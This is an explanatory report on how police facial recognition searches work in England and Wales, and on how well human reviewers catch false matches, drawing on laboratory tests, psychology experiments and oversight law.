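# Designing human oversight of AI identification tools used by police

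## How police identification tools work and where a human decides

Police identification tools are programs that suggest who an unknown person might be. Most of them compare a picture of the unknown person's face (the probe image) with a gallery of stored pictures of known people, and report the ones that look most like it. A human reviewer then judges whether any of them shows the same person. Police may stop or arrest somebody partly because of that judgement, so it matters how accurately the reviewer can make it.

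Police forces run more than 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, a shared store of custody photographs, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that the database holds over 16.5 million facial records. Live facial recognition cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024.

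### One search, from the picture to the arrest

Suppose a shop camera records a robbery, and an officer sends a still of the robber's face to the force's identification unit. The next steps vary between forces, but South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Standard Operating Procedure for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology (RFR)* (2025) describes one version in detail.

Any officer may submit an image if they identify the purpose. A supervisor then reviews whether the search is necessary and is the first person who can halt it. The operator, a trained member of staff who runs the software, can also halt it. Before running a search, the operator must be satisfied that it is lawful and proportionate, and that less intrusive methods have failed or probably would. If the person in the picture is under 13, the forces also require advice from the identification manager, because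 they expect problems with the software's performance on young children.

In a 2019 affidavit in the collection of NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, the researcher Clare Garvie wrote that the accuracy of a search depends in large part on the quality and contents of the probe image. Some editing makes a poor image worse. If someone repairs it with features from photographs of other people, the software cannot separate the original features from the borrowed ones. A search is easiest to stop at this stage, when an operator can reject a blurred or doctored picture before any innocent person's face has appeared on a screen. Garvie counts six points at which human choices shape a search, and four of them come before there are any results to review: which probe image to use, which database to search, whether to edit the picture, and which algorithm to run.

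If the picture is good enough, the software finds the face in it and converts the features into a set of numbers called a template. The software compares templates rather than pictures, and each algorithm needs its own templates, according to *Terminology* (2022) by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the two images are. A threshold determines which scores count as a possible match.

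Suppose the gallery contains the robber, his brother and a stranger, who score 0.91, 0.74 and 0.20 against the still on a scale from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.6, the software reports both brothers. The robber is a correct match. His brother is a false match, meaning a different person whom the software has reported as possibly the same. With the threshold at 0.8, the software reports only the robber. At 0.95 it reports no one, and the robber is a missed match because he was in the gallery but the search failed to report him.

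A force that wants fewer false matches has to accept more missed matches, unless it gets better pictures or a better algorithm. The Home Office's guide for the public, also titled *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), leaves that balance to the police. POST reports that some live systems use a threshold of 0.6. Choosing the threshold is also a human decision, but it applies to thousands of searches at once and is made without looking at any particular face.

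The reviewer now gets a candidate list. At the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, users of the retrospective system see potential matches ranked with their similarity scores. American lists can be very long. According to Garvie's affidavit, the New York Police Department's contain 200 or more candidates. In another case, described in one police department's documents, the person whom police investigated and eventually charged was ranked 319th. Only some agencies show similarity scores.

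In the South Wales and Gwent procedure, the software produces only a "Possible Match", and the operator decides whether it becomes a "Match". The operator can stop the search here by deciding that nobody on the list is the robber. At this stage, the Metropolitan Police policy separates the decision on whether a match is viable from the decision on whether it needs to go to the investigating officer.

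Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the case needs, can also affect the reviewer at this step. A reviewer who would notice differently shaped ears when comparing two loose photographs may overlook the difference when the software ranks the face first and shows a high score beside it.

If the operator declares a match, the investigating officer must recheck it for accuracy and look for corroboration in the other evidence before making an arrest or intervening in any other way. South Wales Police and Gwent Police also tell the officer to follow all reasonable enquiries, even those that lead away from the person the search identified. A match does not supply the legal grounds for an arrest. The officer must still form reasonable grounds to suspect the person of the offence and show that an arrest is necessary when, for instance, asking the person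 to attend the station voluntarily might be enough.

The Home Office relies heavily on the operator and the investigating officer to catch wrong matches. The National Physical Laboratory, an independent testing body, examined the algorithm behind the Police National Database and found that the search returned the right person in 99% of cases where that person was in the database. It also found that in some circumstances the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups. According to POST, the highest false positive rate in the 2025 tests was 9.9%, for Black women at a threshold of 0.8. In its factsheet, the Home Office responds mainly by pointing out that an operator and an investigating officer check every potential match manually, and that forces have reissued their training and guidance. Until a replacement algorithm arrives, the protection against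 the software's uneven error rate is how well those two people compare and judge the images. POST notes that the retrospective technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

### Why a score of 98 is not a 98% chance

The score describes how similar two pictures are. It does not measure how many other people would look just as similar, or whether the wanted person is in the gallery. Some systems show the score as a percentage, and "98%" next to a face is easy to read as near-certainty. Garvie explains that a score of 99% does not mean there is a 99% chance that the defendant is the person in the probe image. The variety of scales also shows how loosely scores relate to probability. Garvie lists systems that report "96.03%", "535.000" with no stated maximum, or a number of stars.

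Suppose that photographs of two different people score 98 or higher once in every million comparisons (an invented rate). A search of 16.5 million records will then return around 16 or 17 strangers with scores that high. If the robber is in the database and also scores 98 or higher, he or she will be one of 17 or 18 candidates, and without other information each has about a 6% chance of being the right person. If the robber has never been in custody and has no photograph on file, all the candidates are wrong, but the results on the screen look much the same.

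If police ran the same probe image against 1,000 photographs, a stranger would reach a score of 98 in only about one search in a thousand. A 98 would then be strong evidence, provided there was some reason to think the robber was among the 1,000. The score is the same in both searches, but the galleries differ in size, and a reviewer who sees only the score cannot allow for that.

With live cameras, the number of false alerts also depends on the size of the crowd. The laboratory tested the algorithm that South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police use on live cameras, and found that it had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist (the gallery in live use). With 10,000 images on the watchlist, the chance of a false alert was at worst 1 in 6,000 for each passer-by who was not on it. If 60,000 people walk past and ten of them are on the watchlist, those figures give about nine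 correct alerts and ten false ones. An officer who relied on the alerts alone would be wrong about half the time, even though each passer-by has only a small chance of triggering a false alert.

False alerts on the street have been much rarer than 1 in 6,000. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. That rate is a share of all faces scanned, which implies roughly 3.3 million scans. A rate of 1 in 6,000 would have produced about 550 false alerts instead of ten. Reviewers see only the alerts, and because about one in 200 of those was false, they get little practice in rejecting them. The count also depends on human judgement, because under the College's definitions an alert is classed as true or false once somebody has compared the images or spoken to the person.

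### Retrospective, live and phone searches

Police in England and Wales use face comparison in three settings, and the reviewer's position is different in each.

| Use | What starts it | What the screen returns | Who reviews it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search | An officer submits a picture after an event | A list of the most similar gallery images | A trained operator, then the investigating officer | Minutes to days, depending on the case |
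| Live facial recognition | A camera picks up a passing face | An alert that pairs the camera still with one watchlist image | An officer on the street, with help from the system's operator | Seconds, before the person walks out of reach |
| Officer-initiated check by phone | An officer photographs someone they are dealing with | Candidate images from galleries the officer selected | The same officer | As long as the encounter lasts |

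The robbery search above is retrospective, and its reviewers have the easiest conditions because the suspect is not in front of them and any urgency comes from the case itself. The Home Office factsheet, for example, describes an identification within ten minutes after several men forced their way into a vulnerable woman's home. For urgent searches outside 7am to 10pm, South Wales Police and Gwent Police require authorisation from the force incident manager, and trained control centre staff do the work instead of the identification unit.

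Live use differs from retrospective and phone searches because nobody has chosen to search for the person on the screen. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for forces, makes this distinction and leaves those searches out of its scope for that reason. Before the software runs, an authorising officer, normally a superintendent or above, approves the deployment, and the force decides who goes on the watchlist. The software then checks every face until one scores above the threshold.

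The officer who gets the alert has to decide whether to approach the person, considering factors such as glare, a head covering or a downward look that may have affected the comparison. The College calls this step adjudication. If the officer dismisses the alert, the matter ends and the person never learns of it. An officer who approaches the person can still dismiss the alert after a conversation, which the College records separately as a "confirmed false alert". Even when the alert is right, the officer needs grounds for any further action. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests, fewer than half.

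These conditions may change as cameras move from vans to lampposts. Computer Weekly reported in June that the Metropolitan Police plans to install fixed cameras across London's West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Officers would monitor the cameras remotely, and the cameras would run only while other officers were on the ground. The officer watching the screen may then be some distance from the officer who makes the stop.

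In a phone check, the same officer decides to search, takes the picture, judges the result and acts on it, so most of the safeguards apply before the search. Gwent Police's *Standard Operating Procedures for the Overt Use of Operator Initiated Facial Recognition*, which South Wales Police shares, allows an officer to use the app only on someone who cannot give their details, refuses to, or appears to have given false ones. The officer must also have another ground, such as suspicion of an offence or concern for a missing person, and must first try less intrusive ways to identify the person, starting with asking. The officer cannot open the app's camera without entering the reason, the grounds, the circumstances and the gallery to search, and stating whether a body-worn camera is recording. Officers may not use force to get the photograph, and a failure to identify someone is not in itself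 an offence.

After the search, the software reorders the stored images, according to Police Professional's *Welsh police forces launch first facial recognition mobile app*, and the officer looks through the candidates. Unlike the operator in the identification unit, the officer has the person present. This gives the officer a far better view of the face than a still from a shop camera, and the officer can check a name or date of birth with the person. The procedure also forbids officers to point the phone at a picture on a computer screen, because that would turn the app into a retrospective search without the operator.

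Fingerprint search and number-plate readers both produce possible matches for a person to check. A fingerprint system compares a mark from a crime scene with stored prints and returns a ranked list, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. A number-plate reader converts a picture of a plate into characters, checks these against a list of wanted vehicles and sends an alert if it finds a match. The officer can catch a misread by looking at the plate, which is much easier than comparing two unfamiliar faces. But even a correct reading doesn't show who is driving the vehicle.

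### What the law asks of the reviewer

In the European Union, the AI Act treats remote biometric identification as a high-risk use and regulates how the supplier must build the system. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current consolidated text, requires the supplier to deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for faults and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, which for a face search surely includes knowing what a score of 98 means. Finally, they must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Paragraph 5 adds a check by two people, with an exception for law enforcement.

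Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". Paragraph 4 lists what they must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", but a system could arguably provide all of these abilities while its reviewers still accepted whatever it returned. The Act does not specify how many false matches a reviewer must catch.

These duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes remote biometric identification. For systems already in service by then, suppliers and the public authorities that use them have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. A police force that installs a face search tool this winter could use it for more than three and a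 half years before it has to comply with Article 14.

The United Kingdom has no statute specific to police facial recognition. Forces rely on their common law powers and on general legislation about data protection, human rights, equality and police evidence. They also rely on the College's guidance for live use and on their own procedures. In its factsheet, the Home Office concedes that this framework is "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". The framework still gives police a legal basis for using the technology, and in June 2026 Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) reported that a court had upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live deployments.

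The government now intends to replace the patchwork with a statutory framework. It announced the framework on 4 November, after a consultation that closed in February, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The framework is to contain specific powers and obligations for users of the technology, and a new independent body will take over and extend the work of the existing overseers. That body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a tool, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). In the same announcement, the government promises a statutory code of practice and compulsory independent testing for bias, and says the new retrospective algorithm will be available to forces from 2027.

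It is unclear how much of this will affect the reviewer's work. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) which duties would go into the legislation and which into the code, and what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice. He had also watched recent live deployments and seen forces working in different ways. When the statement came out on 17 November, the government had not yet presented to Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. Until the bill becomes law, what a reviewer in England and Wales must do with a match depends on guidance, the force's own procedure and the ordinary law of arrest.

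## How often reviewers catch a false match

Psychologists have measured how many false matches people catch, though the AI Act does not set a number that a reviewer must catch. They usually show volunteers two photographs and ask whether both show the same person. Volunteers who judge the faces without the software's answer give an idea of what human eyesight can add, but knowing that answer makes a difference. Volunteers who see it first are closer to the position of a police reviewer, who looks at a face only because the software has reported it as a possible match.

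### Judging the faces alone

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) reports the first published test of people on realistic search results, which used Australian passport photographs. White, Dunn and colleagues searched a database of more than a million photographs with commercial software and kept the eight faces most similar to each applicant. In half of these candidate lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. The other half were target-absent lists, which showed eight strangers. Thirty-six students had to pick out the applicant or answer that he or she was not there.

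With adult faces, the students were right on 45.1% of lists. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) splits this result by type of list. People found the applicant on 45% of the lists that included the applicant, and picked a stranger on 55% of the lists that did not. In a second experiment, passport staff who checked such lists every day scored 48.1%, against 47.6% for untrained people. Only a group of seven specialist examiners did clearly better, at 69.1%.

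Ageing made the task harder, because the two photographs of an adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain the errors on lists that contained no photograph of the applicant, which White and colleagues attributed to the size of the database. In an older experiment, researchers picked the lookalikes themselves from a much smaller collection, and people made errors on about 30% of ten-face lists. Software that searches a million faces can find strangers who look far more like the applicant.

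That software is more than ten years old, and a list of eight faces tests how well reviewers search as well as how well they judge. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) used four current commercial algorithms and single pairs of faces. They compared photographs of about 2,000 people with one another, making nearly nine million comparisons. For each algorithm, they calculated the score thresholds that one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of strangers would exceed. These four thresholds form three score bands, and any pair of strangers that scores within a band is a false match at the band's lower threshold.

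The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band so that the volunteers faced the hardest cases. Each of the 801 volunteers judged nine pairs of strangers and three genuine pairs, all chosen with the same algorithm. They answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the pair showed different people to "absolutely certain" that it showed the same person. They had no training and no time limit, and they did not know the algorithm's result for any pair.

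The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band, about 10% in the middle band (worked back from the published statistics) and 21% in the highest. They recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs, whereas an algorithm set to the strictest of the four thresholds would have made no mistakes on these photographs, because every genuine pair had scored higher than every pair of strangers.

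Edakoth and colleagues found that detection fell from 91.5% to 79% at the highest threshold, while the share of false matches accepted more than doubled. In their discussion, they mistakenly write that detection "dropped by more than half."

The test probably overstates how well reviewers catch false matches in some ways. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which encourages the answer "different". The researchers also counted "I am not sure" as a rejection, although an unsure officer might well pass the match on. The photographs were sharp, frontal and evenly lit, unlike most stills from a shop camera. However, the researchers used the hardest pairs in each band, so the volunteers did worse than they would on a typical false match.

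### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder errors

Raising the threshold removes the false matches with the lowest scores, which tend to be the ones a person would find easiest to reject. The remaining false matches are between the strangers who look most alike.

In a million comparisons between strangers, software with a threshold that one pair in 1,000 exceeds will report 1,000 false matches. About 900 of them fall in the lowest of the three bands, 90 in the middle one and nine in the highest, and one scores higher still. A threshold 100 times stricter leaves only the ten highest-scoring pairs. A reviewer with the volunteers' error rates would accept roughly 88 of the 1,000 false matches but only about two of the ten, assuming the highest-scoring pair is no harder to judge than the nine below it.

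The stricter threshold is therefore much safer overall, though it misses more matches. However, reviewers fail to catch about one in five of the false matches that reach them under the stricter threshold, compared with about one in eleven under the looser one.

Large galleries make false matches harder to catch. If the threshold is set so that one stranger in a million exceeds it, a search of the Police National Database would return about 16 strangers, all scoring higher than any false match in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues had too few people in their collection to find pairs that similar, but they expect reviewers to do worse on such pairs.

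The same person can be fairly good at rejecting one face but poor at rejecting a whole list, because each face is another chance to make a mistake. This explains much of the gap between a catch rate of 79% or more and the results for students, who picked a stranger from over half of their target-absent lists. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 8.5% of single faces and judges eight of them independently will accept at least one on 51% of lists (1 − 0.915⁸). This is only a rough estimate, because real reviewers compare the eight faces with each other.

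### Sensitivity and criterion

The percentages so far depend on both how well people can tell faces apart and how readily they answer "same". A reviewer who rejects every match, for example, would catch all the false ones but also reject all the correct ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures the two factors separately.

In the theory, every pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of similarity. The strength of that impression follows a bell curve for pairs showing the same person, and a lower, overlapping bell curve for pairs showing different people. The reviewer answers "same" whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold.

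Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the mark relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a c of 0 leans neither way, one with a positive c leans towards "different", and one with a negative c leans towards "same".

Both come from two rates. The hit rate is the share of genuine pairs that the reviewer accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of pairs of strangers that he or she accepts:

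d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area below it, so z(0.5) = 0. In the highest band of the 2026 experiment, the hit rate was 0.67 and the false-positive rate 0.21, which give z values of 0.440 and −0.806. The difference between them, d′, is 1.246 (the published figure, calculated from unrounded rates, is 1.24), so the volunteers could tell the pairs apart moderately well. The criterion is −½ × (0.440 − 0.806), or about 0.18, which means they leaned slightly towards answering "different".

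With d′ fixed, a reviewer can accept fewer false matches only by rejecting more true ones. These are the choices open to someone with a d′ of 1.24:

| Criterion | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −1.03 (leans strongly towards "same") | 95% | 66% |
| 0 (neutral) | 73% | 27% |
| 0.18 (the volunteers) | 67% | 21% |
| 1.03 (leans strongly towards "different") | 34% | 5% |

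Reviewers who are told to be stricter reject more false matches, but also more true ones. To catch more false matches without losing true ones, they have to get better at telling faces apart or work with pictures that make this easier.

In the lowest band, d′ was 1.81 and the criterion was 0.46. The volunteers may not have relaxed their standard in the highest band, although Edakoth and colleagues describe the lower criterion there as less conservative. The volunteers saw the bands in random order, and the same genuine pairs enter the calculation for every band. If their threshold for declaring a match stayed the same and the strangers simply looked more alike, the curve for strangers would move 0.57 towards the curve for genuine pairs. The midpoint between the curves, from which the criterion is measured, would move by half of that, so the criterion would fall by about 0.28, which matches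 the fall in the published figures.

### When the reviewer knows the software's answer

None of those volunteers knew that software had picked out the pair. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested what happens when people are shown an answer. They gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet of face pairs, and later excluded 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and believed that a computer or another human had made the decision. In fact the researchers had labelled each pair "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half.

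Volunteers without labels accepted 19% of the pairs of strangers as matches. Those with labels accepted 25% when the label was "same" and 17% when it was "different". The difference between the two labels is well established. The rise from 19% to 25% is less certain, because it comes from comparing different groups of people and the margins of error overlap slightly. It is more relevant to police reviewers, though, because every possible match reaches them with the equivalent of a "same" label.

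The labels did not measurably reduce the volunteers' ability to tell the faces apart. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.39 with no label, 1.38 with "different" and 1.24 with "same", and the margins of error overlapped. Their criterion for answering "same" was 0.27 with the label "different" and 0.05 with the label "same". Sensitivity should have fallen clearly if labels drew attention away from the faces, as earlier researchers had suggested. Howard and colleagues conclude that people looked just as carefully but required less similarity to answer "same" when that was the label. If they are right, automation bias can affect a reviewer who is studying the faces closely.

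Whether the label came from a computer or a person made no difference, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). This matters for the investigating officer in the South Wales and Gwent procedure, who rechecks a face after a colleague has declared it a match.

The labels in that experiment were right only half the time, so following them could not have helped anyone. Carragher and Hancock tested software answers that were accurate enough to be useful. In five online experiments, volunteers judged 84 face pairs alone and then another 84 with the software's answers, while a control group never saw those answers. The researchers used a real algorithm's answers but reversed a few to create errors, usually on the pairs that the algorithm had found closest.

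In the first experiment the software was right on 97.6% of pairs, and the volunteers knew this. With its help, their accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5% and their sensitivity (d′) from 1.67 to 2.34, while the control group hardly changed. Across the experiments with accurate software, sensitivity rose by between 0.71 and 1.28 standard deviations, medium to large by the usual conventions. But the software alone would have reached a d′ of 3.96 in the first experiment. In all five experiments, people with accurate software did worse than the software alone.

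The software got two of the 84 pairs wrong, while the average volunteer with its help got about 14 wrong. Even if that volunteer accepted both of the software's errors, they must have overruled about 12 correct answers. Volunteers also accepted some of the software's errors. When it wrongly labelled two strangers as the same person, accuracy on the pair fell by 15 percentage points on average, although that figure is based on only two pairs.

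Carragher and Hancock then made the software give wrong answers on face pairs that at least 89% of volunteers had judged correctly without help. They expected people to correct these errors and so beat the software. Instead, accuracy on those pairs fell, and the volunteers reached 82.9% against the software's 90.5%. But people did not follow the software regardless of its accuracy. When it was right only 54.8% of the time, its answers did not change their accuracy, even when they did not know how bad it was.

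People differ in how well they use such help. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that some volunteers made no errors with the software's help, and that those who trusted automation more did better with it. The average person is still less accurate than the software. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 volunteers answer before and after seeing the software's answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, while the software was right on 92.3% of pairs. On the pairs that the software got wrong, the volunteers' accuracy fell. Those who had described their first answer as a guess switched to the wrong answer on 33% of these pairs, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain.

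More people have to guess when the picture is poor. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm's answer influenced people more when masks covered part of the faces. Footage of a hooded robber filmed from above presents much the same difficulty.

The finding that people do worse than the software alone only partly applies to live alerts. These experiments count a rejected true match and an accepted false match as equally bad, and they let people answer "same" when the software answered "different". An officer reviewing live alerts never sees the pairs that the software has rejected, so the officer can only discard alerts. That will lose some correct alerts, but it cannot add a false match.

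### When false matches are rare

People miss errors more often when errors are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, report an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a quarter of the different-person pairs when these made up half of the test, and nearly half when they made up a tenth. In the experiments by Howard and colleagues and by Carragher and Hancock, half of the pairs showed different people, whereas about one live alert in 200 on London's streets was false.

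Mueller and colleagues used 160 pairs, 16 of which showed different people, and gave volunteers the answers of real software that was right every time. The volunteers knew that the software had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, but none of them got every pair right. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch", without a similarity score, were more inclined to answer "match" and made more errors on the different-person pairs.

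Some of this lean towards "match" is reasonable. If officers had reviewed the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts of 2024–25 with the error rates of the volunteers in the 2026 experiment, they would have caught about eight of the ten false alerts but rejected about 680 of the 2,067 true ones. No force would accept losing so many true matches, so officers will lean towards accepting alerts. But at a d′ of 1.24, an officer who accepts 95% of true alerts also accepts about two-thirds of the false ones. Officers on the street may do better because they can see the person face to face and talk to them.

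### The case against relying on review

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. According to Green, most research suggests that they cannot. People follow wrong advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor instructions to verify have solved the problem.

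The policies may then do harm, because an agency that trusts its reviewers will adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. When the tool fails, the blame shifts from the officials who chose it to the frontline worker who approved its output. Green's evidence on police includes observations of an earlier live system in London, where officers judged matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

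Much of the other evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge cannot check on the day. A face reviewer can compare both pictures on the screen, and the 2026 experiment suggests that this helps a lot, because even without training, volunteers rejected 79% of the hardest false matches they saw. The crowd of 60,000 described earlier produced nine correct alerts and ten false ones. Reviewers with the volunteers' error rates would pass on about six of the correct alerts and two of the false ones, raising the share of alerts that point to the right person from just under half to about three-quarters.

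So the claim that review adds little is too strong for face comparison. Green's warning about false security is harder to answer. If a force relaxes its threshold because officers will check the results, and the software then reports ten times as many false matches, a million comparisons between strangers would produce 100 false matches instead of ten. At the volunteers' rates, reviewers would accept 11 or 12 of those, slightly more than the ten that the stricter threshold would have produced with no review. The looser threshold would also find more of the people the police want, which may be worth something, but it would cancel out the protection that review provided against false matches.

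The Home Office takes a similar risk by relying on manual checks to make up for an algorithm's uneven error rate. Green would require an agency to show in writing, before adopting a tool, that its human oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review. The experiments here don't give a police force that evidence. Nearly all of them tested volunteers on single pairs of good photographs. The 79% figure comes from people who did not know the software's answer and saw far more false matches than true ones, whereas a reviewer of live alerts knows the answer and hardly ever sees a false match. Both differences probably lower the catch rate, and none of these experiments measured how far it falls when they are combined with poor images.

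Edakoth and colleagues propose considering how well people catch an algorithm's errors before choosing it, which would meet part of the demand. The four algorithms they tested had comparable accuracy, but some made errors that were harder for people to spot. In the highest band, the published statistics imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the worst. Each figure rests on only three pairs of faces, which is too few for a buyer to rank products on. A larger test of the same kind could show which software makes errors that reviewers can spot.

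## Designing the candidate list

Much of a reviewer's error rate depends on the list of faces on the screen, which the police force and its software supplier control. They choose which pictures to search with, how similar a gallery image must be to appear, how many images to show and in what order, and what information to show beside each face.

### Minimum image quality

A force can set a minimum quality for the probe image or leave it to the operator's judgement. The usual measure is the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) cites advice from an American forensic standards body that search software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels, and that 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions.

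They then tested how small a picture can get before human reviewers fail. They took evenly lit, frontal police mugshots, shrank one picture in each pair so that the eyes were between 5 and 30 pixels apart, and asked 100 people whether the two pictures showed the same man. At 10 pixels, which makes the whole face little more than 20 pixels wide, people were right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. At 5 pixels they were right 35.9% of the time. Their confidence was still 77% at 10 pixels and 70.7% at 5, so a force cannot count on reviewers to notice that a picture is too small to judge.

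Training does not make up for poor image quality. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier test by Norell and colleagues, in which 17 forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance stills. The experts were right on 94–99% of pairs with the best stills and on 45–54% with the worst.

A face search with a poor picture still produces a list of candidates unless a threshold excludes them all. The first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a face search, in Detroit, began with three surveillance stills of a theft. The image analyst at the Michigan State Police noted the poor quality of the picture, but the search of some 49 million licence and arrest photographs went ahead. Two algorithms returned 243 candidates each. An expired driving-licence photograph of Williams, who was later arrested, was ninth on one list, and the analyst selected it after finding several features that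 looked consistent with the picture.

Williams's current licence photograph was also in the gallery, but neither algorithm listed it, and the second algorithm did not list the expired one either. These omissions were some evidence against the match, although a difference in age or pose between the photographs could also explain them. A screen that grouped each person's photographs and marked those missing from the list would have shown the analyst these omissions.

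British inspectors found similar carelessness this year. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account of the police inspectorate's report, mentions users who uploaded blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the full report on the algorithm behind the Police National Database, describes searches in which a small face in the background caused a false recognition. The system lets an operator mark the eyes of the right face by hand and run the search again. A force could require that step for any picture with more than one face.

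A minimum resolution will rule out searches for some crimes, because no better picture exists. At 10 pixels the force loses little by not searching, since a reviewer's choice from the list would be close to a guess. Between 10 and 64 pixels it may lose a useful lead, so a force could reasonably allow such searches for serious offences, provided that it tells the investigating officer the picture fell below the minimum. The minimum has to apply to the original file, because enlarging a picture adds pixels without adding detail.

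### Threshold

The average number of innocent people's images that score above the threshold is a simple product:

expected innocent candidates = gallery size × false match rate

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search returns about 19 innocent candidates on average. At one in 100,000, it returns about 190. The force would need a rate of one in 19 million to bring the average down to one.

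This calculation assumes that a false match rate from a test collection also holds for this gallery and this probe image, and that the list has no maximum length. It also counts images rather than people, and many people have several images. The laboratory's gallery contained about 180,000 police images of about 116,000 people. At that ratio, 19 images would show about 12 people. The size of the database is also uncertain, since POST counts only 16.5 million facial records.

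An average also doesn't show the large differences between searches. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in its gallery, 3,513 times with the volunteer's reference image included and 3,914 times without it. When the image was absent, any candidate above the threshold was false.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches with a false candidate, all volunteers | Black women | White men |
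|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for White volunteers returned a false candidate 0.04% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false candidates for Black volunteers came from searches for women. Searches for volunteers under 42 also returned more false candidates than searches for older volunteers. At 0.85, the laboratory did not find the differences statistically significant.

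A false candidate directly harms a lookalike in the gallery, not the person in the probe image, and most false candidates share that person's demographic group. In searches the laboratory weighted to match the ethnicity and sex of people police arrest, a threshold of 0.70 protected everyone, because only 13% of the searches then returned anybody. But it also raised Black women's share of the top-ranked false candidates to 9%, from 4% with no threshold.

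These rates come from a gallery about a hundredth of the size of the real one. At 0.80 the laboratory found at least 0.027 false candidates per search, which would rise to nearly three in a gallery 106 times as large. The true figure could be quite different. It could be lower because Black women made up a sixth of the test gallery but about 1% of the arrests that the laboratory used for its weighting, so the real database probably contains a smaller proportion of the faces that this algorithm confuses most. It could be higher because police images may be less clear than the volunteers' photographs, in which the eyes were about 200 pixels apart, and Merino and colleagues note that blur and low resolution can increase false candidates.

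In September 2024 police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a stricter threshold. It reversed the decision the following month. According to council documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the change had significantly reduced the bias, but the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of losing investigative leads. Ministers first heard of the problem in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The public did not learn of it until December 2025.

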